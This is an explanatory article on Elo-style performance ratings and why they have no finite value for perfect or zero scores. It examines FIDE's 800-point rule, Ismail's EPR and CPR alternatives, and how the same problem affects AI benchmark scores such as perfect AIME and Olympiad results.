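# Can an Elo-style performance rating compare AI models that score perfectly or zero on a benchmark?

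## What is a performance rating, and why does a perfect score have none?

A performance rating measures how strongly a chess player performed in a single tournament or match, given the score and the strength of the opponents. It is part of the Elo system, which chess organizations have used to rank players since 1960. People now also use the system in tennis, football and the evaluation of AI language models. One line of arithmetic gives the performance rating for nearly every result, but it has no finite answer when a player wins every game or loses every game.

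AI evaluators face the same problem. They test models mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers, and occasionally a model gets everything right or everything wrong. Its percentage score is clear, but placing it on a common scale of ability with models that made some mistakes requires another number, which may come from the results or only from the evaluator's judgment. Chess officials have faced this choice for half a century, and medals have sometimes depended on it.

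### From ratings to scores and back again

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, designed the system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The International Chess Federation, known as FIDE, followed in 1970. Every player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings yields a forecast of the result. The economist Mehmet Ismail (2023), in *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts*, writes the forecast in its now common logistic form, in which a player with rating A beats an opponent with rating B with probability

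1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Two players with equal ratings have even chances. A lead of 100 Elo points gives the stronger player about a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. At 400 points the odds are ten to one, or about 91%, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Because a draw in chess counts as half a point, the "win probability" is strictly an expected score per game. An expected score of 0.75 could mean three wins and a loss in every four games, or two wins and two draws.

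Only differences between ratings matter. If FIDE added 1,000 points to every player's rating, no forecast would change. FIDE (2023) describes the scale in its rating regulations as "an arbitrary one". Ratings have meaning because they come from players' results against others in the same pool.

After each event officials compare a player's score with the forecast and move the rating up or down accordingly. A performance rating answers a related question: what rating would have needed no adjustment? It is the rating at which the player's expected score against those opponents equals the score obtained. To find it, suppose the player scored m points in n games against opponents with an average rating of Ra. The expected score per game must equal m/n, so the odds must equal m/(n − m), points won over points dropped. Taking the logarithm of the odds and multiplying by 400 turns them back into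 Elo points:

R = Ra + 400 · log10(m/(n − m)).

For example, Fabiano Caruana scored 8.5 points in 10 games against opponents with an average rating of 2802 at the 2014 Sinquefield Cup, one of the best results in chess history. His ratio of points won to points dropped was 8.5/1.5, or 5.67, which has a base-10 logarithm of 0.753. Multiplying that by 400 gives 301 points, and adding them to his opponents' average gives a performance rating of 3103.

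The formula replaces all the opponents with their average, a simplification that will matter more for benchmarks than it usually does in chess. Suppose a player wins two games against 2000-rated opponents, then wins one and loses one against 2800-rated opponents. Intuitively, this player performed at about 2800. The exact calculation finds the rating at which the expected scores against each opponent add up to three, the player's actual score, and gives 2807. The formula uses three points out of four against an average of 2400 and gives 2591. The two methods give nearly the same result when the opponents are close in strength, as in most elite tournaments.

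### Ten wins out of ten

If the player wins every game, m = n and the number of points dropped is zero, so the formula divides by zero and there is no performance rating. The rating grows without limit as the score approaches perfect. A score of 99 out of 100 puts a player 798 points above the opposition, 999 out of 1,000 gives a lead of 1,200, and 9,999 out of 10,000 gives 1,600. Each tenfold cut in the share of dropped points adds roughly another 400. A score of zero has no performance rating either, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Using the exact method instead of the average does not help, because an expected score of n in n games would require certainty in each game, and the Elo curve never reaches certainty at any finite rating difference.

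The infinite rating comes from what ten wins can and cannot rule out, and shouldn't be read as a finding about the player. To see this, we can calculate how probable ten wins in ten games would be for players of various strengths, assuming that every opponent is rated 2000, the games are independent, and there are no draws.

| Player's true rating | Chance of winning one game | Chance of 10 wins in 10 | Chance of exactly 9 wins in 10 |
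|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 2200 | 76% | 6.4% | 20.3% |
| 2400 | 90.9% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| 2800 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 9.1% |
| 3200 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The probability in the nine-win column rises with the rating, peaks at 2382, and then falls, because a 3200-rated player would hardly ever drop a game to such opponents. The peak is the obvious estimate of the player's strength, and it is exactly the rating that the performance formula gives for nine points out of ten. The ten-win column has no peak, because its probability keeps rising towards 100% as the rating increases, steeply at first and then more slowly.

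So a perfect score sets a lower bound on a player's strength but no upper bound. A 2000-rated player would win all ten games only about once in a thousand attempts, so it is safe to conclude that this player is stronger than that. But the ten wins barely help distinguish a rating of 2800 from one of 3200. A 2800-rated player would win all ten with probability 90.5%, and no higher rating can make that result more than about a tenth more probable. More wins would raise the lower bound, since a 2200-rated player would win twenty straight games only about four times in a thousand, but there would still be no upper bound. If a player loses every game, the results set an upper bound but no lower bound.

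Ismail proves that the ordinary performance rating is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value under which the observed results are most probable, for every interior score, meaning every score other than zero and full marks. Let w be the chance of winning one game. The probability of exactly m wins in n games is a constant times w^m · (1 − w)^(n−m). Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives m(1 − w) = w(n − m), whose solution is w = m/n. (For half points, Ismail doubles both numbers, so 8.5 out of 10 becomes 17 out of 20.) The proof does not apply to a perfect score or a zero. With m = n, the expression becomes w^n, which increases until w reaches 1, and no finite rating corresponds to w = 1.

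Caruana won the first seven games of that 2014 tournament. The formula had no value for that streak and produced one only after Caruana's first draw, even though the seven straight wins were a better performance than the final result.

### Questions as opponents

Ismail lists the evaluation of large language models among the possible uses of performance ratings, and a benchmark is much like a tournament. The model is the player, each item (a question or task) is an opponent, and a correct answer counts as a win. The model's score m/n is its accuracy, the share of items it gets right. An opponent's rating corresponds to an item's difficulty, which is on the same scale as the models' abilities. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty gets it right half the time. With these substitutions, the performance formula applies unchanged.

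The analogy between chess opponents and benchmark questions has limits. Chess opponents already have ratings from earlier games, but a new question has no difficulty rating until someone estimates one, normally from which other models have solved it. Benchmarks also tend to mix very easy questions with very hard ones, which is when the average-opponent shortcut is least accurate. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter right, whereas the Elo curve lets a very weak player's chances approach zero. Questions are also less likely than chess games to be independent. If ten questions all depend on the same trick, answering them all correctly is closer to beating one opponent than ten, so it is weaker evidence than the table above implies.

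Exam designers arrived at the same curve in a different way. Item response theory, or IRT, is a family of statistical models that psychologists and testing organizations use to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)). This is the Elo curve with e in place of 10 and without the factor of 400. Its unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, which equals about 173.7 Elo points. More elaborate models add a term for how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers, or for lucky guesses. Unlike a tournament performance rating, IRT does not need the opponents' ratings, here the question difficulties, in advance. But because it uses the same curve,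 it has the same problem with perfect and zero scores, which its users have to resolve when they choose an estimation method.

Accuracy is well defined even at the extremes. A model that answers all 200 questions correctly has an accuracy of 100%, and a model that answers none correctly has an accuracy of 0%. The problem arises when accuracy, which stops at 0% and 100%, is converted to an ability scale that has no ends. Suppose the 200 questions are equally difficult. Going from 100 correct answers to 101 raises a model's performance rating by about 3.5 Elo points, going from 198 to 199 raises it by about 121, and going from 199 to 200 would make it infinite.

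Stretching the top of the scale makes sense because cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% halves the number of failures, which may be a large improvement, while cutting it from 50% to 49% is hardly noticeable. An ability scale is also meant to help predict how a model will do on items it has not yet faced, which accuracy on one set of questions cannot do by itself. But the fewer errors a model makes, the more its position on the scale depends on each one, and if it makes none, there is no way to calculate how far up the scale it belongs.

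### FIDE's 800 points

Chess officials could not leave perfect scores unrated, because FIDE uses performance ratings to award individual medals at the Olympiad, the world team championship, and to decide who has earned a "norm", one of the results a player must collect to become a grandmaster. Officials used to calculate these ratings by hand from a printed table, which converts a player's percentage score into points to add to the opponents' average rating. The table uses a slightly different curve from the logistic formula, but the two are close over most of its range. For example, a score of 75% adds 193 points in the table and 191 by the formula.

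FIDE's table gives a rating difference of 800 for a perfect score and −800 for a zero score. FIDE writes in its regulations that the difference for a zero or full score is "necessarily indeterminate but is shown notionally as 800".

The convention doesn't account for how many games the player won. Ismail points out in *Complete Performance Rating (CPR) instead of Tournament Performance Rating (TPR)*, an article for the news site Chessdom, that one win against a 2000-rated player gives a performance rating of 2800, and so do eleven straight wins. A player of exactly 2000 strength would, by the Elo formula, get the single win half the time and the eleven wins about once in two thousand attempts. Ismail has proposed two replacements that depend on the number of games. The Estimated Performance Rating (EPR) uses a probability threshold, and the Complete Performance Rating (CPR) adds an imaginary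 draw.

The convention also creates a large jump just below the perfect score. FIDE's table adds 444 points for scoring seven and a half out of eight and 800 for scoring eight out of eight, so half a point in the last game can change the rating by 356. For Caruana's run in 2014, the table would have given a performance rating of 3593 after seven wins and 3098 after three more games, all draws. Few people would conclude from three draws against some of the best players in the world that Caruana was almost 500 points weaker than previously thought.

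The rule may have decided a medal at the 2024 Women's Olympiad in Budapest. Dana Kochavi, a reserve player for Israel, won all eight of her games against opponents with an average rating of 1876. FIDE's table added 800 points, giving her a performance rating of 2676, the highest of the event, and she won the gold medal for reserves. The silver medallist scored seven out of eight against much stronger opponents, who averaged 2124. The table added 336 points to that average, giving her a performance rating of 2460.

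The gold medallist's 216-point margin depends entirely on the size of the bonus, which is not derived from the games. With any bonus below 584 points, the silver medallist would have ranked higher. Some chess organizations use a simpler rule, with a 400-point bonus that is also not derived from the games. The rule takes each opponent's rating, adds 400 for a win or subtracts 400 for a loss, and averages the results. For the same tournament results, it gives the gold medallist 2276 and the silver medallist 2424, if the silver medallist's missing point was a single loss or two draws.

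If draws are ignored, a player of 2460 strength, the level of the silver medallist's performance, would win all eight games against 1876-rated opponents about 76% of the time. A player of 2676 strength would do so about 92% of the time. Eight wins are therefore a little more likely under the higher rating, but they are also likely under the lower one, so they are not enough to tell whether the gold medallist performed better or worse than the silver medallist. She beat everyone she played, and how she would have done against the stronger field is unknown.

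The chess site Lichess reported a starker case. Eman Sawan, a 16-year-old rated 1972 who played on the top board for Palestine, started an Olympiad with seven wins out of seven against opponents rated just above 1800. Her performance rating was above 2600, and Lichess gave her a decent chance of finishing ahead of established grandmasters, while warning that the measure tends to be less accurate for perfect or near-perfect scores. If her official rating was right, she had about one chance in nine of starting this way. In an event with hundreds of players, a few will have such a start, so a strength of 2600 is hardly needed to explain hers.

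FIDE's own rules treat extreme scores in different ways. FIDE calculates a newcomer's first rating as if the player had also drawn two games against 1800-rated opponents. A newcomer who wins five games against 1800-rated players therefore counts as having scored six out of seven and starts at 2109. One who wins eight starts at 2166, so a longer winning streak gives a higher rating. (FIDE caps initial ratings at 2200 and disregards a zero score in a newcomer's first event.) FIDE's *Tie-Break Regulations* (2024) define a "perfect tournament performance" from each opponent's rating separately, as the lowest rating whose expected score is at least the score obtained. For a zero score, FIDE had to add a special clause that puts the player 800 points below the weakest opponent. A perfect score gets a finite rating without such a clause only because FIDE's table rounds probabilities to two decimals.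 Any lead above 735 points therefore counts as certain victory, and the player lands 736 points above the strongest opponent.

The 800-point rule is still in force after the 2024 controversy. FIDE amended its rating regulations in October 2025, but it changed a different limit. Until then, officials had treated any rating gap above 400 points as 400 when updating a player's rating, which guaranteed a top player at least 0.8 points for every win over a much weaker opponent. According to the Chess.com report *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, the full gap now counts for players above 2650. The amended regulations still list 800 for a perfect score, and the tie-break rules still use the same table to calculate the tournament performance rating.

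Perfect scores still produce impressive figures. ChessBase's *7/7 points, rating performance 2955!* (2026) reported one from the Olympiad in Samarkand in September. The 800-point rule would give 2955 for a perfect score against opponents averaging 2155. For the 2028 Olympiad, FIDE again plans to award the board medals by performance rating, to players who have completed at least eight games. That minimum keeps a single lucky win from earning a medal, but it would not have changed the result in Budapest, where the gold medallist had played exactly eight games.

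## How do the two proposed ratings stay finite?

For a perfect score, both of Ismail's ratings depend on the games and on Ismail's choice of a probability threshold in EPR or an imaginary draw in CPR.

### A ceiling on the probability

To calculate EPR, Ismail still looks for the rating that makes the observed score most probable, but he caps that probability at a threshold t, which he sets at 0.75.

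Written out in full, the probability of scoring m out of n is

P(w) = C(n, m) · w^m · (1 − w)^(n−m),

where w is again the chance of winning one game and C(n, m) is the number of orders in which the wins can fall. EPR takes the w that makes P(w) as large as possible without exceeding t, and converts the odds w/(1 − w) into a rating in the usual way.

For an interior score the ceiling makes no difference. P(w) peaks at w = m/n, which gives the ordinary performance rating, so we only need to check that the peak never rises above 0.75. Going from a score of m to m + 1 multiplies the height of the peak by

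(1 + 1/m)^m / (1 + 1/(n−m−1))^(n−m−1).

Since (1 + 1/k)^k grows with k, this ratio is below one for low scores and above one for high scores. The peaks are therefore lowest in the middle and highest at the two ends, where the player has won exactly one point or dropped exactly one. For n games, the height at these ends is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is 0.5 for two games, 0.387 for ten, and approaches 1/e, about 0.368, as the number of games grows. The probability of an interior score therefore never reaches 0.75, so EPR equals the ordinary rating for all interior scores, which is Ismail's main theorem.

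For a perfect score, P(w) is w^n, which rises with w until both reach 1. Setting w^n = t gives w = t^(1/n). With t = 0.75, EPR is the strength at which a player would have a 75% chance of repeating that score against the same opponents. For a zero score, the same method gives w = 1 − t^(1/n).

Against opponents rated 2700, the formula gives these ratings:

| Score | Chance of winning one game, 0.75^(1/n) | EPR |
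|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 75.0% | 2891 |
| 3/3 | 90.9% | 3099 |
| 5/5 | 94.4% | 3191 |

Ismail applies EPR to famous winning streaks in football, tennis and chess. One is Bobby Fischer's run of 20 straight wins in 1970 and 1971, against opponents whose estimated ratings average 2702. With t = 0.75, his EPR for the streak is about 3437. Caruana's EPR for his seven wins in 2014, against stronger opponents, is about 3344. FIDE's bonus would instead put Fischer 91 points behind Caruana, because the bonus does not increase with Fischer's 13 extra wins.

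The choice of threshold greatly affects the rating. For losing both of two games against 2700-rated opponents, the first version of the paper gives a rating of 2547 in the text but 2376 in the table, a difference of 171 points. The table's figure follows from t = 0.75. The figure in the text is what t = 0.5 would give, so it may be left over from a draft with a different threshold.

### What a threshold of 0.75 means

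Statisticians know t^(1/n) as a lower confidence limit. Suppose an analyst who sees a perfect score declares that the player's true chance of winning a game, w, is at least t^(1/n), and declares nothing after any other score. The declaration is false only if w is below t^(1/n), in which case the probability of a perfect score, w^n, is below t. So whatever the player's strength, the analyst makes a false declaration with probability less than t, and the limit has a confidence level of 1 − t. The limit is called exact because the probability of a false declaration approaches t as w approaches the limit from below.

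Analysts who want a lower limit usually choose t = 0.05, for 95% confidence. At t = 0.75 the confidence is only 25%. A player slightly weaker than the EPR would still make the perfect score almost three times in four, so it would be a mistake to read EPR as a level the player has shown they can reach. Here is what different thresholds give for ten wins in ten games against 2000-rated opponents:

| Threshold t | Confidence 1 − t | Rating for 10/10 |
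|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2183 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 2331 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 2458 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 2614 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2916 |

Once t falls below (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), the ceiling starts to cut off the peaks of interior scores, and the rating for those scores no longer matches the ordinary one. This happens if t is lowered to 0.05 to get a rating that is both cautious and finite. For example, nine wins in ten against the same opponents give an ordinary rating of 2382, at which this score has a probability of 0.387. A ceiling of 0.05 excludes that rating. The most probable ratings still permitted are 2083 and 2911, one on each side of the peak, and the rule doesn't specify which to use.

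A ranking can't use the ordinary performance rating for scores between zero and perfect and the 95% limit for perfect ones. Nine wins in ten would then be rated 2382, and ten wins in ten only 2183. The order reverses because the ordinary rating is a best estimate and the 95% limit is a cautious lower limit, so EPR cannot be both.

The theorem therefore rules out only low thresholds. Any t from 0.5 up to just under 1 agrees with the ordinary rating for every interior score and every number of games. Depending on t, ten wins against 2000-rated opponents can give any rating from 2458 upwards.

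### One game or two half-points?

EPR also depends on what counts as one result. Two wins in two games against 2700-rated opponents give an EPR of 3024 if each game counts as one result. Ismail counts in half-points to allow for draws, which doubles both m and n. This doesn't change the EPR for a score between zero and perfect, because m/n stays the same, but a perfect 2/2 becomes 4/4 and its EPR rises to 3151.

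Scoring a draw as half a point implies an assumption about how often players draw. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives the probability model that the Elo system implicitly uses, in which each game behaves like two independent contests for half a point each. If p is the chance of winning each half-point, the player's probability of winning the game is p², of losing it (1 − p)² and of drawing it 2p(1 − p). Two equal players would therefore draw half their games. Two straight wins have a probability of p⁴, so they are better evidence of strength than in a game without draws, such as tennis.

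Under EPR, the disputed 2024 Olympiad medal would have depended on whether results were counted in games or half-points. Counted in games, the gold medallist's eight wins give an EPR of 2451, behind the silver medallist's 2462. Counted in half-points, they give an EPR of 2573, well ahead. The result is just as sensitive to the threshold t. Raising t from 0.75 to 0.77 would put the gold medallist back in front even when counting in games.

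Benchmarks have the same ambiguity when a task consists of several smaller checks. A model that passes 50 programming tasks, each with four tests, has a perfect score of either 50/50 or 200/200. When the count is large, each doubling adds about 120 Elo points to the EPR, even though the model has done nothing more. If the four tests in a task tend to pass or fail together, the larger count overstates the evidence.

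### An imaginary draw

Ismail offers CPR as a practical alternative for people without a computer. It builds on the fact that a draw between equally rated players changes neither rating. CPR is the rating R that would stay unchanged if the player scored m points in n games and also drew with an opponent rated R.

To turn the definition into a formula, add the draw to the ordinary performance rating. The player now has m + ½ points from n + 1 games, and the average rating of the opposition has become (n · Ra + R)/(n + 1). So R must satisfy

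R = (n · Ra + R)/(n + 1) + 400 · log10((m + ½)/(n − m + ½)).

Collecting the R terms on the left gives

R = Ra + ((n + 1)/n) · 400 · log10((m + ½)/(n − m + ½)).

Both m + ½ and n − m + ½ are always positive, so the logarithm of the fraction is always finite. For a perfect score, the fraction is 2n + 1. Eight wins out of eight against opponents averaging 1876 give 1876 + (9/8) · 400 · log10(17), or 2430, and seven out of eight against opponents averaging 2124 give 2439. Ismail published the same values for the two Olympiad medallists. Carissa Yip won her first seven games at the US Women's Championship against opponents averaging 2308, for which the formula gives 2846, matching the figure in Chessdom's *Carissa Yip with perfect 7,0/7 and 2846 CPR* (2024).

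The draw keeps the rating finite only because the formula averages the opponents' ratings. Ismail told Chessdom that if Yip had started the tournament at 2846, won the same seven games and drawn with a 2846-rated player, her rating would have stayed the same. That is true if the eight opponents are replaced by their average. But if each game counts separately, the draw has no effect, because a player is expected to score half a point against an equally rated opponent. A 2846-rated player would be expected to score about 6.7 points in the other seven games, so winning them all would raise Yip's rating. Her rating would rise from any other starting point too, so when CPR is calculated game by game, no finite rating satisfies its definition, which is the same problem the ordinary performance rating has.

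Ismail objected that FIDE's bonus rewards one win as much as eleven. CPR fixes that case, giving 2382 for one win against 2000-rated opposition and 2594 for eleven, but it still ranks one win above nine wins and a loss, which give 2353. This happens because of the averaging. The imaginary opponent is as strong as the player, so including it raises the average opposition, and the formula's factor of (n + 1)/n carries that increase into the player's rating. The effect is largest in short events, and with one game the factor is two.

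For scores near 50%, CPR is almost identical to the ordinary rating, because the factor of (n + 1)/n cancels the effect of the extra half-points. For example, six out of ten against 2000-rated opponents gives 2070 on both ratings. The two differ more as scores approach zero or perfect, where CPR is always closer to the opponents' average than the ordinary rating is.

### Half a win and half a loss

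Statisticians used the logarithm in Ismail's formula long before CPR. In the 1950s, J. B. S. Haldane and Frank Anscombe separately studied what happens to estimated log odds when a count is zero, and the usual remedy, adding ½ to each count, is often named after both. In a long test, the average error of the estimated log odds normally shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Adding exactly ½ to the successes and ½ to the failures removes that part of the error and leaves a much smaller one. CPR adds the same halves but then multiplies by (n + 1)/n, which reintroduces an error proportional to 1/n.

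The half-count correction also follows from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption when analysts know little about the quantity they are estimating. The prior gives more weight to strengths at which a game would be more informative. On the rating scale, it is proportional to the square root of w(1 − w), which is largest for a player equal to the opposition and falls for much stronger or weaker players. Multiplying it by the probability of the observed score gives an expression proportional to w^(m+½) · (1 − w)^(n−m+½), which peaks at w = (m + ½)/(n + 1). The odds at that point are (m + ½)/(n − m + ½), the same as those given by the half-count correction.

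The half-count correction adds half a win and half a loss, which in chess make a draw. It is therefore an imaginary draw too, but against an opponent of average strength, whose rating stays fixed however highly we rate the player. This version does work game by game. A very strong player would expect nearly a full point against such an opponent, so a draw holds the player's rating down. The English Chess Federation also includes a fictional draw against an opponent of "nominal rating" in its performance ratings, and FIDE uses two imaginary draws for newcomers.

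Mark Glickman's *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes two general ways to keep estimates finite. An analyst can add a small fraction of a win and of a loss between every pair of players, or between every player and a "phantom player" of fixed strength. Adding a phantom player of average strength, with a weight of one half, gives the half-count correction.

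Glickman suggests choosing the size of the fraction by asking an expert a question that requires no statistics: if a player wins one game against an opponent and we know nothing else about either, how likely is the same player to win the next? Among the rules for perfect scores, the half-count and EPR, counted in games, both imply 75%, CPR implies 90%, and FIDE's 800 points imply 99%. Most chess players would find 99% absurd after one game.

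The next table applies all these rules to opponents rated 2000.

| Rule | 1 out of 1 | 9 out of 10 | 9½ out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary performance rating | none | 2382 | 2512 | none |
| FIDE's table | 2800 | 2366 | 2470 | 2800 |
| EPR, perfect scores counted in games | 2191 | 2382 | 2512 | 2614 |
| EPR, perfect scores counted in half-points | 2324 | 2382 | 2512 | 2736 |
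| CPR | 2382 | 2353 | 2440 | 2582 |
| Half-count correction | 2191 | 2321 | 2400 | 2529 |

Each rating in the last column is the one we would get by adding a fraction of a win and an equal fraction of a loss to the ten real wins. The half-count adds 0.5 of each. CPR is equivalent to adding 0.36, EPR to adding 0.30 when counted in games or 0.15 in half-points, and FIDE's bonus to adding 0.10. For a long winning streak, the rating is roughly Ra + 400 · log10(n/d), where Ra is the opponents' average rating, n is the number of wins, and d is the added fraction of a loss. The analyst chooses d, while Ra and n come from the tournament. Halving d raises the rating by about 120 points.

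Some values of d are still better than others. With a large pool of players, an analyst can set aside some of the games, fit the ratings to the rest using various values of d, and keep the value that best predicts the games set aside. Glickman recommends this method, called cross-validation, and illustrates his methods on the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. A value chosen this way reflects how players in that pool tend to perform. With only a single perfect score, an analyst has no other results to test the choice against, and Glickman warns that a very small set of results, or one in which some players almost always beat others, may also contain too little information to choose d.

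### The case for the two ratings

Ismail's argument is mostly about consistency and fairness. EPR has a value for every possible score and agrees with the established rating wherever that exists, so adopting it would change only the results that now need a special rule. CPR doesn't always match the established rating, but it is simpler to calculate. Ismail argues that using it for perfect scores would make performance ratings more accurate and fairer, though he isn't calling for anyone to revise past medals. His argument against FIDE's flat bonus is convincing, because both ratings take account of the number of games and the bonus does not. He gives much less reason to prefer 0.75 to another threshold, or an opponent of the player's own strength to one of average strength.

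Ismail (2024) also uses CPR in *Performance Rating Equilibrium*, as part of a system that rates all the players in a tournament together. An ordinary performance rating relies on the opponents' ratings from before the tournament, even if some of them then played far better or worse than expected. Ismail instead looks for a set of ratings, one for each player, that would all remain unchanged if everyone started with them and then made the same scores. At the Palma de Mallorca Grand Prix in 2017, Levon Aronian and Dmitry Jakovenko both scored 5.5 out of 9. Jakovenko had the slightly higher ordinary performance rating, 2824 to 2821, but in equilibrium Aronian leads by 2857 to 2840 because his opponents did better in the event than their ratings had suggested. The idea builds on *Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions*, which had already argued that a player's performance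 should take into account the opponents' own opponents.

Ismail proves that at least one such equilibrium exists. His proof requires a finite rating for every player, so he uses the CPR for players with perfect or zero scores. Any finite rating predicts slightly less than a full score for a player who won every game, as Yip's 6.7 out of 7 shows. The equilibrium ratings therefore can't perfectly predict such a player's score, although Ismail describes them as doing so for everyone.

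An equilibrium of this kind could be useful for AI evaluation, since a new benchmark's questions have no ratings before models attempt them. Ismail names language models as a possible application of this equilibrium, EPR and CPR, but his worked examples all come from sport. The research he cites on language models concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, so the opponents are other models. He leaves open several steps needed to apply EPR or CPR to a benchmark: estimating how difficult each question is, deciding what counts as one result, and choosing a threshold or an imaginary opponent that suits questions rather than chess players.

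## Where do AI benchmarks reach their ceiling or floor?

Leading AI models seldom score perfectly or zero on a whole benchmark. Far more often, several score in the nineties, too close together to rank. Perfect and zero scores occur mostly on short tests, on single tasks within longer tests, and when evaluators give credit if any of several attempts succeeds.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

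Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. To measure this, they compare the gap between the first- and fifth-place models' scores with the gap that chance alone could produce.

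Chance matters because the questions are only a sample of those the benchmark could have contained. A model with score s on n questions has a standard error, the typical size of the chance error in its score, of √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root, so that a few benchmarks with enormous numbers of questions don't dominate the results. They then combine the standard errors of the first and fifth models into one for the gap, SE, and calculate

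R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, index = e^(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. SE depends on the square root of the number of problems, which is about 22 here, and comes to 3.4 percentage points. The one-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.3 times SE, which gives an index of 0.92.

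By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks are saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of them reach 0.9. That count depends heavily on using the square root of the number of questions in the formula. If we use all 500 questions for MATH-500 instead, its SE falls to 0.7 points and its index to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated every benchmark with its full number of questions, the order changed little, but only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same category out of five. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

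A high index doesn't require high scores either. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation because a better kind of model may still outscore the group. If five models all scored exactly 100%, SE would be zero and R would be 0/0. Akhtar and colleagues describe such cases as rare and add a small constant to the denominator to handle them. Any positive constant gives an index of 1, so its size doesn't matter, unlike the size of the fraction of a loss that keeps a performance rating finite.

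Age and test size had the most consistent association with saturation. The saturation rate was 43% for benchmarks released in the past two years and 55% for those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller SE and a lower index for the same gap between models. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to rule out a benefit.

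### Perfect scores and near misses

No model in the MATH-500 top five had a perfect score, which is typical. Another example is the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students that many AI developers use as a benchmark. Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which the company has retired as saturated, ends in April 2026 with top scores of 98.13%, 96.88% and 96.88%. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* page tracks 35 models on that year's problems, and the best has 99.2%. However, LLM Stats' *AIME 2025* page lists three models at 100.0%: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. LLM Reference and LLM Stats both collect scores from elsewhere, and LLM Reference often has no record of who ran the test or how.

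The *AIME 2026* test set has 30 problems, so scores on a single pass move in steps of 3.3 percentage points. A score of 99.2% must therefore be an average over several passes, for example 119 correct answers in 120 attempts over four passes. With one more correct answer, that score would be perfect and the model would have no performance rating.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is shorter still, with six problems worth seven points each. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn full marks in July 2026. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies announced perfect scores. A year earlier, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had earned 35 of the 42 points. Full marks are remarkable on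 problems this hard, but a model with a 90% chance of solving each one would still solve all six 53% of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a success rate of 1.00 on 35 challenges from Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, with ten attempts at each. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had also reached 1.00, with 30 attempts at each. Because the figures are rounded to two decimals, one failure in 350 attempts would also appear as 1.00. That failure would give the model a finite performance rating, 1,017 Elo points above the challenges.

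Whether a model gets a perfect score can also depend on how evaluators count repeated attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four similar prompts, and each model tried every prompt six times. If a family counts as solved when at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, 14 of the 18 models score 100.0%. On single attempts, no model scores 100%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 97.8%. If all 16 attempts must succeed, its score drops to 92.4%. Epoch AI, a research organization, similarly found that the earlier GPT-5 succeeded in 69% of its attempts at four of the hardest AIME problems but solved every problem at least once in four tries.

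Kelly and colleagues calculated most of their margins of error with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results many times and records how much the score varies. This didn't work for the perfect scores, because samples drawn from 136 successes contain only successes, so the margin would have been zero. For these scores they used the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 97.3% to 100%. Converted to Elo points, that range starts about 620 points above the difficulty of the families and has no upper limit.

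### Zeros, and tasks that every model solves or fails

Leading models get exact zeros mainly on parts of a benchmark. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 visual tasks, such as counting the connected shapes in an image, with five items each. In July, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. It solved 9 of the 85 items overall, more than any of the other five models, while three human participants averaged 96%. The zeros on individual tasks add little information beyond the low overall score. If GPT-5.5 had the same 10.6% chance of solving each item, we would expect zeros on about ten tasks.

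*Embodied Playground* (2026), a robotics benchmark from October, reports a better-supported zero score. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the harder tasks in a group called Lock, even with a second attempt. The published percentages imply that this result covers 32 test conditions. The model solved 28% of the easier half of the group within two attempts.

Some reports of a zero score don't say how many problems were attempted. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents fully solved none of "several" open problems in theoretical physics. Failing all of three problems is consistent with a much higher success rate than failing all of thirty, so readers can't calculate even an upper limit on the agents' ability from this report.

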